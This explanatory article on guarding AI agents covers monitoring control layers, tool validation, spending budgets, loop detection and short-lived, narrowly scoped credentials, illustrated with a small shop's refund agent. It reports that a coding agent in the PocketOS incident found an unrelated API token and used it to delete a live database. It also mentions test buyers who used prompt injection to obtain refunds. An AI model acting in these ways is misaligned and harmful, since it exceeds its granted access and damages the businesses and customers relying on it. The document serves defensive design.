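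The result supports checking for ambiguous records, but the numbers could easily have been different because the researchers ran each scenario only once per condition. If both versions had been equally likely to change the wrong record, two such errors would still have occurred in the same version about half the time. The authors reply that code-based checks need no repetition because they give the same answer every time. This is true for a given call, but the model writes different calls on different runs, and only repeated trials can show how often it writes a harmful one that the checks miss.

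The difference in completed tasks is also hard to interpret. A person stepped in to confirm a plan or choose a record in 8 of the 25 trials with the layers on and in none with the layers off, so some of the six extra completions may be due to that help. The researchers switched the layers off together, which makes it impossible to tell from the results which one helped most. They leave testing the layers separately to future work.

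The study has several other limitations. The researchers tested their own system in a single application, using GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was cheap and relatively weak. A current model would probably send fewer malformed requests, which would make validation look less valuable. The claim that the system was 13.5 times faster than a person isn't a measurement, because the manual times come from industry benchmarks.

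In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which an agent sold goods to difficult buyers. They used a language model to create 50 buyers of five kinds, including some who invented personal crises to get a lower price and some who used prompt injection to get refunds. The agent's lowest acceptable price was $90. The control layer checked each of the agent's actions before it took effect, and could approve, change or block it, or pass it to a higher authority.

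Without the layer, GPT-5.4 took at least one unsafe action in 88% of negotiations, and only 12% ended in a deal that broke no rules. With the layer, it took unsafe actions in 0% of negotiations, and 96% ended in a deal that broke no rules. The abstract reports the improvement for several models, but these figures are for GPT-5.4 alone. The 0% result also partly follows from the test's design, because the layer blocks the same kinds of violation that the researchers count.

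A separate comparison on the same 50 buyers is more informative, because it shows what each part contributes:

| Version of the seller | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Code checks only the lowest price | 42% | 50% |
| A monitor blocks all violations | 0% | 62% |
| Control layer that only blocks | 0% | 60% |
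| Control layer that also replaces blocked offers | 0% | 94% |

Putting the rules in the prompt didn't help. Checking one rule in code helped a lot, but left the agent free to break the others. The versions that only blocked forbidden offers were as safe as the full layer, but they closed far fewer deals and took more than eight rounds on average, compared with about three for the full layer. The full layer did better because it replaced a forbidden offer with the nearest allowed one, for example changing $85 to $90.

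Shi and colleagues also compared their control layer with ToolGuard, which turns written policies into code that allows or blocks each call. Neither let a violation through, but 60% of negotiations ended in valid deals with ToolGuard, compared with all of them with the control layer. The ToolGuard setup allowed only one retry after a rejection, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that ToolGuard is worse in general.

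The shop shouldn't copy the automatic replacement, though. Raising an offer to the minimum protects the seller in a negotiation, but if the harness lowered every excessive refund to the maximum allowed, anyone who asked for €400 would get a full refund. The researchers acknowledge that a buyer who works out their rule could similarly hold every offer at the seller's lowest price, and they didn't test for that. An error that explains the limit lets the model correct its request without the harness setting the amount.

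### Requests that are valid, permitted and wrong

A schema can check whether a refund is permitted, but not whether it is correct. Suppose a customer mentions orders 4127 and 4131 in one email and complains about a mug in 4131. If the model refunds the mug in 4127 instead, every check passes, because the order exists, it belongs to the sender, its number appears in the email and the amount is within the limit. The checks also pass if the model refunds €35 for a chip that warranted €5, or refunds a customer who falsely reports a broken mug.

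Schemas can even hide an error by making a wrong request look valid. *SilentProbe* describes a test in which a model had to find certified pre-owned cars through a car-search service. The documentation listed only "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified cars. In all 23 attempts, the model searched for used cars and got plausible results for the wrong search. Adding the missing value to the list fixed the problem.

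The refund tool includes "other" among its reasons so that the model doesn't have to choose a false one. Without it, if a present arrives a week after the birthday and no listed reason fits, the model may choose "not_delivered", and the shop's records will then show a lost parcel. The harness can send every refund marked "other" to an employee, who can also see when the list needs a new entry.

Sigdel and Baral also found errors of this kind. When they replaced prose with schemas, malformed calls fell, but valid but unhelpful calls rose from an average of 0.93 to 3.03. Part of that increase comes from how they counted, because only a well-formed call could be classed as valid but unhelpful. A weak model that formats its calls correctly still has to choose the right action.

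To catch such a request, a person or a program has to compare it with the facts. For larger refunds, an employee does this at an approval gate by reading the email beside the proposal. For smaller ones, the shop may rely on its caps if it decides that an occasional wrong refund of €35 costs less than having someone read every email.

### What the tools cost to maintain

The refund tool has about six rules: the order exists, it belongs to the sender, the bank hasn't returned the money, the total stays below the price paid, the total stays below €50, and the order is unambiguous. Testing each rule with one legitimate and one forbidden call requires at least twelve tests. Writing these takes much longer than connecting the agent directly to the payment provider, and somebody has to rerun them whenever the refund policy, the order system or the provider's interface changes.

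Mistakes in a tool definition can stop the agent from doing legitimate work. In Sohail and Haider's evaluation, the tool for updating clients lacked default values for some contact fields, and five calls in a row failed before somebody corrected it. They describe careful design of these definitions as critical. Their best definitions reused the validation rules from the application's own forms, so the schema given to the model always matched the checks the software ran. If the shop's employees already enter refunds through a form, the agent's tool should call the same code.

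A tool can break because of changes elsewhere, even if nobody has edited it. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) lists such changes among the common causes of failure, along with invalid arguments. A team that uses a ready-made connector will usually still have to write a narrow tool around it. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 arguments in 2,501 public interface descriptions and found that only 15.2% had any restriction that software could check.

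The easiest way to reduce this work is to offer fewer tools. The shop's agent can no longer change addresses, and an employee sends the replies. That leaves three tools to maintain, which read an order, draft a reply and refund an order. Only the refund tool needs all four checks.

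## Execution budgets that stop runaway runs

The checks on the refund tool are applied to each call separately. An agent that searches for the same missing order 500 times passes every time, because each search is valid. An execution budget stops such a run by limiting what one run, or all the runs in a day, may consume.

### Why long runs cost so much

Every model call includes the whole history of the run. Suppose the shop's prompt, its tool definitions and a customer's email come to 4,000 tokens, and each pass through the loop adds another 1,500 for the model's request and the result. The first call reads 4,000 tokens, the second 5,500 and the third 7,000. Over n calls, the model reads this many tokens:

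4,000n + 1,500 × n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of calls, because every later call reads each earlier step again.

| Model calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74,000 | $0.15 | $0.04 |
| 15 | 217,500 | $0.44 | $0.08 |
| 100 | 7,825,000 | $15.65 | $1.15 |

The costs use the November 2026 rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, which start at $2 per million input tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same rates for GPT-6.2 Sol. Output costs more, at $10 per million tokens, but the total output cost grows only in proportion to the number of calls. At 300 output tokens per call, 100 calls add $0.30.

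The last column assumes prompt caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. For Sonnet 5.5, storing new text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.10. In the 100-call run, storing the text costs $0.38 and rereading it costs $0.77. The total still grows faster than the number of calls, but much less steeply. A run of 100 calls costs 27 times as much as a run of eight, compared with 106 times without caching.

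The shop shouldn't count on the caching discount when it sets limits. If a run waits six minutes for a slow tool, the cached text expires and the shop pays to store the whole history again on the next call. Caching also works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so the shop gets no discount if its harness puts the current time at the top of every prompt.

A cheaper model helps less in a runaway run than you would expect from its base price. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens, but $0.50 per million once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The shop's run would pass that threshold at its 66th call. Without caching, 100 calls would cost $2.56, compared with $0.78 if the lower rate applied throughout.

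On an ordinary day, handling 40 emails at eight calls each costs the shop about $6 in input tokens on Sonnet 5.5 without caching. A fault that keeps the agent running all night is a bigger risk.

### Limits for a run, a day and each tool

The shop can base its limits on trial runs with old emails. Suppose most runs take between three and eight calls, and an email without an order number takes about ten. A limit of 15 calls leaves some room. Fifteen calls cost about $0.48 including output, so $0.50 is a reasonable cost limit per run.

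| What the harness counts | Limit per run | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | Does not apply | 80 |
| Model calls | 15 | Covered by the cost limit |
| Model cost | $0.50 | $10 |
| Orders read | 10 | 200 |
| Drafts written | 3 | 100 |
| Refunds paid | 1 | 20 |
| Total refunded | €50 | €500 |

The estimate of the shop's worst loss assumed one refund per email, a limit that is only now enforced. The daily cap matters more than the per-email limit. If the shop's records show that it has never paid more than €400 in small refunds in one day, a cap of €500 will rarely delay a legitimate refund. It also cuts the worst daily loss from €2,000 to €500, even if 300 emails arrive. Nothing previously limited how many orders could be read, but now a fault can expose at most 200 a day.

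A limit on calls can't replace the limit on cost, because a few calls can be expensive. Anthropic estimates that a 500 kB research paper in PDF form contains about 125,000 tokens. If a customer attaches a file that long and the harness adds its text to the context, eight calls process a million extra input tokens and cost about $2 more. The cost limit stops that run before its second call. Shortening attachments and long tool results before they reach the model is better still.

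A cost limit does not replace limits on tools, because an action can do a lot of damage while using very few tokens. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to repair a computer service by repeatedly restarting it. The paper presents a design for large server clusters and reports no measurements, but it also recommends combining budget caps with limits on how often an agent may act.

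### Budgets inside budgets

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, offer a formal version of these limits. They define a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), which covers everything the harness needs to know about one run:

| Part | Meaning | For one support email |
|---|---|---|
| I | What the agent receives | The email and the sender's address |
| O | What it must deliver | A draft reply, with a refund request if needed |
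| S | The skills and tools it may use | Read an order, draft a reply, refund an order |
| R | Limits on resources | The per-run limits above |
| T | The start time and maximum duration | Ten minutes from the first call |
| Φ | What counts as success | The draft answers the complaint and any refund passes the checks |
| Ψ | What ends the run regardless of success | A limit, the end of the ten minutes, an employee's cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

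Reaching any one limit ends the run, however much remains of the others.

The contract also requires that when an agent hands work to other agents, the budgets it gives them total no more than its own. Suppose the shop's agent could start five helpers, and each of those could start five more. If each of the 31 agents had its own $0.50, a single email could cost $15.50. Ye and Tan's rule caps the total at $0.50.

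The rule is useful even to an organisation with a single agent if the harness treats the day's budget as the parent and each run's budget as a child. When a run starts, the harness reserves $0.50 from the day's $10, and when the run ends, it returns whatever is left. Without reservations, 30 runs that start at the same time after $9.90 has been spent could all proceed because $0.10 remains, and together they could spend another $15.

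Ye and Tan acknowledge that the harness gets a call's token count only after the call returns, so it can refuse the next call but can't stop a large one halfway. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness halted it.

The shop can make this gap much smaller. It can count the tokens it is about to send, and it can set a maximum length for the model's answer. Before each call, the harness then checks that:

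cost so far + cost of the text to send + cost of the longest allowed answer ≤ $0.50

The 15th call sends 25,000 tokens, which cost $0.05. If the answer can't exceed 2,000 tokens, it adds at most $0.02.

A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, shows how little code a basic version takes. Its "circuit breaker" counts model calls and tokens, and checks both counts before every call. But it compares the token limit only with tokens already used, so the last call can still exceed it. At the tutorial's default limit of 15,000 tokens, the shop's run would pass the check after two calls, with 9,500 tokens used, and finish the third call at 16,500. The default would also cut off any email that needs a fourth call, so a team that copies the code has to choose its own limits.

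The harness can show the model how much of its budget remains. This may lead the model to use less of it, but does not enforce the limit. Ye and Tan cite work by Han and colleagues, who found that models often exceed a tight token budget set in the prompt.

### When a trigger keeps starting new runs

A per-run limit does not cap the number of runs. Suppose a program checks the shop's mailbox every two minutes and starts a run for each unread email. One email sends the agent into a loop, and the harness stops the run at its limit of 15 calls. But the program marks an email as read only when its run succeeds, so it starts another run for the same email two minutes later. This happens 1,890 times between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. At $0.48 a run, the shop spends about $900, even though no run exceeds the limit.

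The code in the freeCodeCamp tutorial has this weakness, because both counters reset at the start of every run. The tutorial argues that a breach should raise an exception, an error that halts the program unless other code handles it, because nobody can overlook one. But its own loop handles the exception and returns an ordinary result marked as a failure. A scheduler that doesn't check that result will start the next run.

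The shop's daily limit stops the same fault after 20 runs, or 40 minutes, and caps its cost at $10 per calendar day. The harness has to keep the daily count in a database because a crash would reset a count kept in memory, and crashes are a common reason for runs to restart.

The harness can also limit attempts on each email, leaving it for an employee after two failed runs. The tutorial's log stores a hash of each run's input, a short code that is always the same for the same input. This makes repeated attempts easy to find, although the tutorial doesn't use it to block them. The shop can count attempts using the identifier that every email already carries.

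Someone could deliberately exhaust the day's budget by sending hundreds of emails. A limit of five runs per sender makes this harder, but an attacker can use many addresses, so the daily limit is still necessary. If an attacker uses up the day's budget, the staff answer emails by hand until the next day, as they did before the shop had an agent.

### Catching a loop before the limit

An agent that starts repeating itself on its third call will waste 12 more before it reaches the 15-call limit. To catch it earlier, the harness can record the tool, arguments and result of every call. When a call and its result match an earlier pair, the harness returns an error that suggests a different step, such as asking the customer for the order number. On the third match, it ends the run.

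Comparing the results as well as the requests avoids some false alarms, because an agent may have good reason to repeat a request whose answer can change, such as whether a parcel has arrived. The harness should also compare each call with every earlier call in the run, not just the last one. Otherwise, an agent that alternates between searching by name and by email address never appears to repeat itself.

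Exact comparison misses an agent that rewords the same search, such as "broken mug", then "mug broken", then "damaged mug". The harness can catch this by counting the calls since the run last made progress. For the shop, progress means finding a new order, saving a draft or requesting a refund, and five calls without any of these would end the run. Progress is easy to define for an agent with three tools, but much harder for one that does open-ended research, where a long series of fruitless searches may be normal. Loop detection can save money, but the fixed limits have to remain for the loops it misses.

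### What to do at the limit

Once a run reaches a limit, the harness blocks further model and tool calls. If a refund is already on its way to the payment provider, the harness lets it finish, or passes it to an employee if the outcome is unclear. The harness then releases its lock on the order.

The harness then puts the email in an employee's queue, with a list of the orders the agent read, any draft it wrote, any refund it paid and the limit it reached. Without that list, the employee might refund the customer again. The draft needs a clear label as unfinished, since the agent may have written it before finding the right order.

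Neither the agent nor the harness should raise the limit to let a run finish. An employee can approve another attempt with a larger budget after reviewing what happened. Handling the email by hand is often better, because an agent that has failed to find an order in 15 calls may well fail in 30. Ye and Tan mention a study by Liu and colleagues in which larger tool-call budgets alone did not improve agents' performance.

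When the shop reaches its daily limit on refunds, the agent can keep reading orders and drafting replies, but any further refunds wait for an employee. When the shop reaches its limit on model cost, no new runs start that day. An employee needs an alert in both cases, or the emails will pile up unnoticed.

### How much limits save

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted every problem once with a contract and once without. With a contract, average token use fell 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%.

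The contract's cap of 50,000 tokens explains little, if any, of the saving. Average use with the contract was 7% of the cap, and the variance the paper reports is too small for any of the 70 runs to have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the cap can't have stopped any of them. The saving must have come mostly or entirely from other differences between the two conditions. With the contract, the agents could make three rounds of changes and six model calls, and their prompts showed how much they had used. Without it, they could make six rounds of changes and had no usage information. The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the limits on rounds and calls.

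The 90% figure is a poor guide to what the shop would save on ordinary emails. Without the contract, the standard deviation was about 72,700 tokens, more than twice the average, so much of the total probably came from a few very long runs, which are where limits save the most tokens.

The drop in problems solved, from 42 to 37, could be chance (p = 0.13), but the test was too small to rule out a serious loss. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a range from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of two. Even if the drop is real, agents under the contract used about 6,500 tokens for each problem they solved, compared with 58,000 without it. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the failures. The shop passes them to an employee, whose time costs much more than the tokens.

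Another experiment in the paper found no violations of the rule on delegated budgets in 50 trials, which was close to inevitable because the software enforces the rule when it hands out the budgets. The agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 was also in this experiment, but it didn't count as a violation because the rule covers what agents receive, not what they use. A smaller test on 24 writing tasks produced a more useful result. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract finished the same task.

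### The $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan begin with a story that opens many articles about agent budgets. Late in 2025, two agents in a team of four began asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

Ye and Tan cite an article on the website TechStartups. Goryachev, writing about how agents hand work to each other, says that article reported the account of one person, Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to the company GetOnStack, and warns that the original account also advertises the company's product, a platform with built-in spending limits. All the versions therefore seem to come from a single source that was promoting a product.

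The weekly costs in ZenML's version of the story ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) total $25,658, and its summary doesn't account for the other $21,000 or so of the $47,000. The versions also disagree about how the loop ended. According to Ye and Tan and the freeCodeCamp tutorial, the team discovered the cost when the invoice arrived. In ZenML's version, the team found the runaway process and stopped it in the fourth week. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed copy of the original post, describes the team watching the bill climb week by week, which is hard to reconcile with a loop that nobody noticed. None of these versions includes an invoice or a log.

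The amount is possible. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from that year, costs $3 per million input tokens. To spend $47,000 on input at that price in eleven days, the agents would have had to send about 165,000 tokens every ten seconds. Two agents with very long histories could do that, particularly if several conversations got stuck at once.

The story is best treated as an illustration. Agents can repeat themselves for days if nothing stops them, but one unverified account can't show how often this happens or what it usually costs. It is also weak evidence for GetOnStack's proposed remedy. The company claims it spent six weeks writing 3,500 lines of code for infrastructure that costs $800 a month. ZenML comments that existing tools and ordinary engineering could have solved many of the problems. A limit of 15 model calls would probably have ended the loop within minutes.

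### Limits that frameworks and providers set

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks (libraries that supply most of the harness), including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight can limit the number of iterations and the running time, and all but LangGraph fully support token limits. The comparison doesn't cover which limits are on by default, so a team that builds on a framework may be wrong to assume that someone has already set sensible ones.

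Default limits vary widely and can change with an update. Older versions of LangGraph stopped a run after 25 steps, while version 1 allows 10,000. The newer limit gives the shop no practical protection, because on a model that can read a million tokens at once, its run would fill the available space at the 665th call. By then the shop would have spent about $668 on input without caching. In 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK stopped after 10 turns by default, and Google's Agent Development Kit stopped after 500 model calls. Those 500 calls would cost the shop about $378. These defaults apply to each run separately, so none would stop the mailbox program from starting another.

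Most limits set by providers don't serve as a budget. A rate limit controls how fast a customer can send requests, so a loop that makes one call every ten seconds may never reach it. Prepaid credit works as a rough cap if automatic top-ups are off, but it isn't always available. For example, Anthropic offers no prepaid option to customers who use Claude through its Amazon and Microsoft marketplace offerings, and bills them after use.

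A budget set in a billing console may only trigger an alert. The standard budget tools in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services send a notification when spending passes the chosen amount, but don't stop it unless the customer sets up a further action. In 2025, OpenAI's monthly project budget also only sent an alert, whereas Anthropic refused further requests once a workspace reached its spending limit. An alert sent on Saturday night is little use to a shop where nobody checks email until Monday.

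Because providers change these settings, the shop should test its own. It can create a separate key for the agent, set the limit to $1 and keep sending requests to see whether they fail. If requests still succeed when spending is well past $1, the setting is only an alert, and the shop's protection depends on the limits in its harness.

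## Access that expires and reaches only what the task needs

An agent that can run commands may find a working key to a company's hosting account and use it to send requests directly to the host, bypassing the checks in the company's own tools. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms.

### The PocketOS deletion

Crane, the founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. He wrote that on Friday 24 April a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

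To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also permitted every other operation. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the volume holding the live database. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

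On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect vehicles. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

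Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the token and the request, but not about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both, and he quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the request only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Some copy survived, which supports Railway's account, but PocketOS couldn't see or restore it on the morning its customers needed it.

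Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* from August 2025 describes tokens for a single project, so Crane was wrong to say that every token had full access. He seems to have been right about operations, because Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists tokens for an account, a workspace or one environment of a project, but none that permits only domain changes.

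The token's permissions allowed the deletion whatever the agent's reason for requesting it, so they are firmer evidence than the agent's "confession", which received a lot of press coverage. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*, the head of a security company calls this explanation revealing. But a model writes such an answer after the event, from the text in its context, so the answer may not describe what led to the request.

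Railway has since removed the quickest way to cause such a loss. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already could. Railway also delays deleting the backups. In November 2026 it let workspace administrators see and revoke every workspace token. Until then, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), only a token's creator could do so.

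### What an expiry date would have changed

The table takes one change at a time and leaves the rest of the case as it was, including the immediate deletion.

| Change | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| The token expired the day before | Prevents it |
| The token lasts one hour, and the agent finds it within that hour | None |
| The token reaches only staging | Should prevent it, because Railway ties such a token to one environment |
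| The token reaches only the live environment | Probably none, because Railway describes no limit on operations |
| The token permits only domain changes | Prevents it, but Railway's documentation lists no such token |
| The agent can't read the file with the token | Prevents it, unless another token is within reach |
| The run has a deadline of ten minutes | Probably none |

Shorter lifetimes make an agent less likely to find a working token. Suppose PocketOS changed its domains once a month and needed a token for an hour each time. A one-year token would work for 8,760 hours, while twelve one-hour tokens would work for 12 hours in total, a reduction of more than 99%. But an hour is still long enough for a nine-second deletion, so the damage an agent can do with a working token depends on the token's scope.

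Limiting what a key can reach doesn't replace an expiry date, either. If someone copies a key that can only read the shop's orders but never expires, they can read every new customer's address for years.

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CyberScoop reports that it recommends a verified identity and short-lived credentials for each agent, and the Directorate's own summary calls for strict limits on privileges. The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, but choosing an expiry date from a menu is just as easy for a small organisation.

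### A separate identity for each workflow

In *Securing non-human identities*, Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, divide access into three parts: who is asking, what proves it, and what that identity may do. They compare these to a traveller, a passport and a visa. The PocketOS agent used its owner's valid token, so Railway treated the request like one from any of the company's own scripts.

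A separate identity for the shop's support agent lets the shop give it fewer permissions than the owner has, see in the provider's log which workflow made a request, and cut off the agent without stopping anything else. Being able to cut it off separately matters most if the agent would otherwise share the checkout's payment key, because revoking that key would stop sales.

The shop can set this up in an afternoon:

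1. List every system the workflow contacts. For the support agent, these are the mailbox, the order system, the payment provider and the model provider.
2. At each one, create an account or token for this workflow alone, with the workflow and its owner in the name, such as "support-agent-live-maria".
3. Create a second set for trial runs, which reaches only test data. Never put both sets on the same machine.
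4. Select the narrowest scope on offer, and set an expiry date.
5. Try something forbidden with each new token. The trial token should fail to read a live order, and the order token should fail to change one.
6. Revoke the old shared token, and see whether anything breaks.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because providers often preselect the broadest choice. In Cloudflare's *Create app-scoped API tokens for Flagship* (2026), the menu starts at "Entire Account", and the user has to pick individual apps to narrow it. Buildkite runs automated tests and software releases on machines it calls agents, which are not LLM agents. According to Buildkite's *Give agents only the access they need*, new tokens for these machines have full permissions unless someone restricts them. On Railway, choosing "No workspace" creates a token for everything the user can reach, although it sounds like the most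 cautious option.

In the fifth step, a test that checks only the status code would wrongly show that the staging token can change the live system. When Railway refuses a request because the token lacks permission, it returns the code 200, which normally means success, and puts the refusal in the body of the response.

A separate identity also creates a risk if several people can instruct the agent. For example, an employee who packs parcels and has no right to issue refunds could get one issued by asking an agent that does. Podala Narasimha recommends exchanging the user's credential for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, so that each tool allows only what both may do. The shop can get most of the benefit by having the harness check who made the request and whether that person may make it.

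### Secrets the agent can't read

None of the support agent's three tools can open files, so the agent can't search them for access tokens. The harness holds the payment key and never passes it to the model.

The coding agent an employee uses to maintain the harness is more dangerous. It runs on a laptop, often with all the employee's permissions, and the project folder may contain a settings file with the live payment key. Something close to this happened at PocketOS. The shop should keep live keys in its hosting provider's secret store, which passes them to the harness when the harness starts, and leave only test keys on the laptop. It should also search the laptop for older tokens and revoke them, since deleting a file doesn't cancel the token inside it.

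A sandbox only partly substitutes for removing the keys, because Claude Code's own file tools work outside it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* also warns about this.

For agents that need to call an outside service themselves, Anthropic describes placing a proxy, a small program that forwards requests, outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding it. This stops the agent from copying or leaking the key, but not from using it. If PocketOS had run a proxy that added its Railway token to any request, the deletion would still have gone through. The proxy therefore needs a list of permitted requests.

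Keys also leak through shared code. Hutchings and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted more than 28 million secrets published in public GitHub repositories in one year. If GitHub finds a Cloudflare token in a public repository, Cloudflare revokes it automatically. A small team gets that protection without doing anything, but only for services that take part.

### Exchanging a stored secret for a short-lived token

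The harness needs some lasting way to prove its identity, but it doesn't have to use a lasting secret for every request. Many services support OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The exchange works like this:

1. An employee approves the harness once, in a browser, and chooses what it may reach.
2. The service gives the harness a refresh token, which goes into the secret store.
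3. At the start of a run, the harness sends the refresh token to the service and receives an access token. On Railway, access tokens last one hour.
4. The harness makes its requests with the access token and discards it when the run ends.

An access token that ends up in a log file will have expired by the time most people could find it. The refresh token is used less often, so it has fewer chances to leak. But if the agent can read the refresh token, exchanging it for short-lived access tokens protects nothing, because the agent can get new ones itself.

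Revoking access doesn't always take effect at once. When a Railway user withdraws approval, the refresh token stops working immediately, but an access token already issued can keep working for up to an hour, so a shop that finds its agent misbehaving also has to stop the run.

With workload identity federation, the harness needs no stored secret. The platform that runs the harness signs a statement naming the workflow, and the service checks the signature before it issues a short-lived token. GitHub lists this as an alternative to stored keys for Anthropic's and Google's models. Federation works only on platforms that can sign such statements, so an organisation that runs its harness on an office computer will probably need the secret store.

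### Deadlines and leases for a run

Runs need a time limit too, and the shop's runs already have a ten-minute limit. The harness can check the clock before every call, but it can't if it freezes, so something outside the harness should also enforce the limit.

Hosting platforms can do this, though their default limits vary. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents from a code repository, stops the agent's step after 20 minutes. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, other jobs in the same workflow can run for six hours unless the team sets a limit. That would include the shop's refund code if the shop put it in one of those jobs.

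A deadline doesn't work well for things a run holds, such as the lock on an order. If the harness locks order 4127 and then crashes, nothing releases the lock, so the customer's next email about her mug can't lead to a refund. The solution is a lease, a permission that ends after a short time unless the holder renews it. If the lease lasts two minutes and the harness renews it after each pass through the loop, the order becomes available again within two minutes of the crash.

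The lease has to last longer than the slowest normal step, or healthy runs will lose their locks. The harness should renew it only when a pass finishes, because a background timer would keep renewing the lease for a run that had stopped making progress. The ten-minute deadline still applies, however often the harness renews the lease.

If the computer pauses for three minutes in the middle of a run, the lease expires and a second run takes over the order. The first run then resumes as if it still held the lease. To prevent both runs from acting on the order, the harness gives each new lease a higher number, and the refund tool rejects any request with an older number. The shop's rule on total refunds would usually block a second payment anyway, but the number also protects actions that have no total to check, such as editing an order.

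### Temporary machines

A coding agent can work on an isolated virtual machine instead of an employee's laptop. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) describes virtual machines that a team creates for one job and destroys afterwards. The shop could put the harness code, some anonymised emails and the test credentials on such a machine. An agent searching there for tokens would find only test ones.

That holds only while nobody connects the machine to anything important. Railway lets users attach these machines to the private network of an existing environment, where they can reach its databases. If the shop attaches one to its live environment, the agent may put the shop's orders at risk even though the laptop is safe. Podala Narasimha would give such machines no credentials and usually no outside network access, and would create a new one for each session so that nothing planted in one session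 affects the next.

Teams often rely on the last line of a script to destroy the machine, but that line never runs if the script crashes. The shop should set a maximum age when it creates the machine, or run a daily job that deletes any machine more than a day old. It should also check saved copies for keys, because Railway can store a checkpoint of a machine's files, and a key in that checkpoint may remain after the machine is deleted.

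### Scheduled agents that nobody remembers

Suppose that in November the shop sets up a second agent to draft answers to questions about Christmas delivery. Every morning it reads new emails and the courier's timetable. In March it is still running, with access to customer emails and a budget for model calls, and the employee who set it up has left.

Railway's *Changelog #0317* (2026) introduced recurring agent jobs that users can create with one sentence in plain language. A job might review production errors every weekday at 8 a.m., for example. Users can pause and resume a job, but the announcement doesn't mention end dates. If a platform doesn't provide an end date, the team has to add one.

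GitHub Agentic Workflows has a "stop-after" setting that prevents new runs after a given date or period but lets current ones finish. According to GitHub's *Ephemerals*, rebuilding the workflow doesn't change the cutoff unless somebody explicitly requests it, so a routine update can't extend the agent's access by accident. A fixed date is safer than a period because GitHub's pages are inconsistent about whether the period starts at the build or the trigger.

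GitHub switches off scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity, but small companies shouldn't rely on this. It doesn't cover private repositories, and activity in a repository doesn't show that anyone still reads the agent's output.

On other platforms, the harness can read an end date from its settings and exit if the date has passed. The settings should also name the person who may renew the agent. Before renewing it, that person looks at the last few runs, asks whether anyone used the results, and removes any access the agent no longer needs. The agent's credentials should expire on the same day, because switching off a schedule leaves them valid.

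For the shop, the lifetimes might look like this:

| What expires | After | Who or what can renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease on an order | 2 minutes | The harness, after each pass |
| Run | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Access token | 1 hour, or less if the service allows | The harness, for the next run |
| Temporary machine | 1 day | Nobody; an employee creates a new one |
| Stored credential | 90 days | Its named owner, by replacing it |
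| Scheduled agent | 90 days, or the end of its purpose if sooner | Its named owner, after looking at recent runs |

### When expiry breaks something

A three-hour job will outlast a one-hour token. Buildkite had a similar problem with the server that connects LLM agents to its service. Sessions ended after seven days, and somebody had to log in again through a browser. Buildkite's *Remote MCP Server sessions refresh automatically and add a redirect confirmation step* describes the replacement, in which access tokens last one hour and the software renews them in the background for up to 30 days of continued use.

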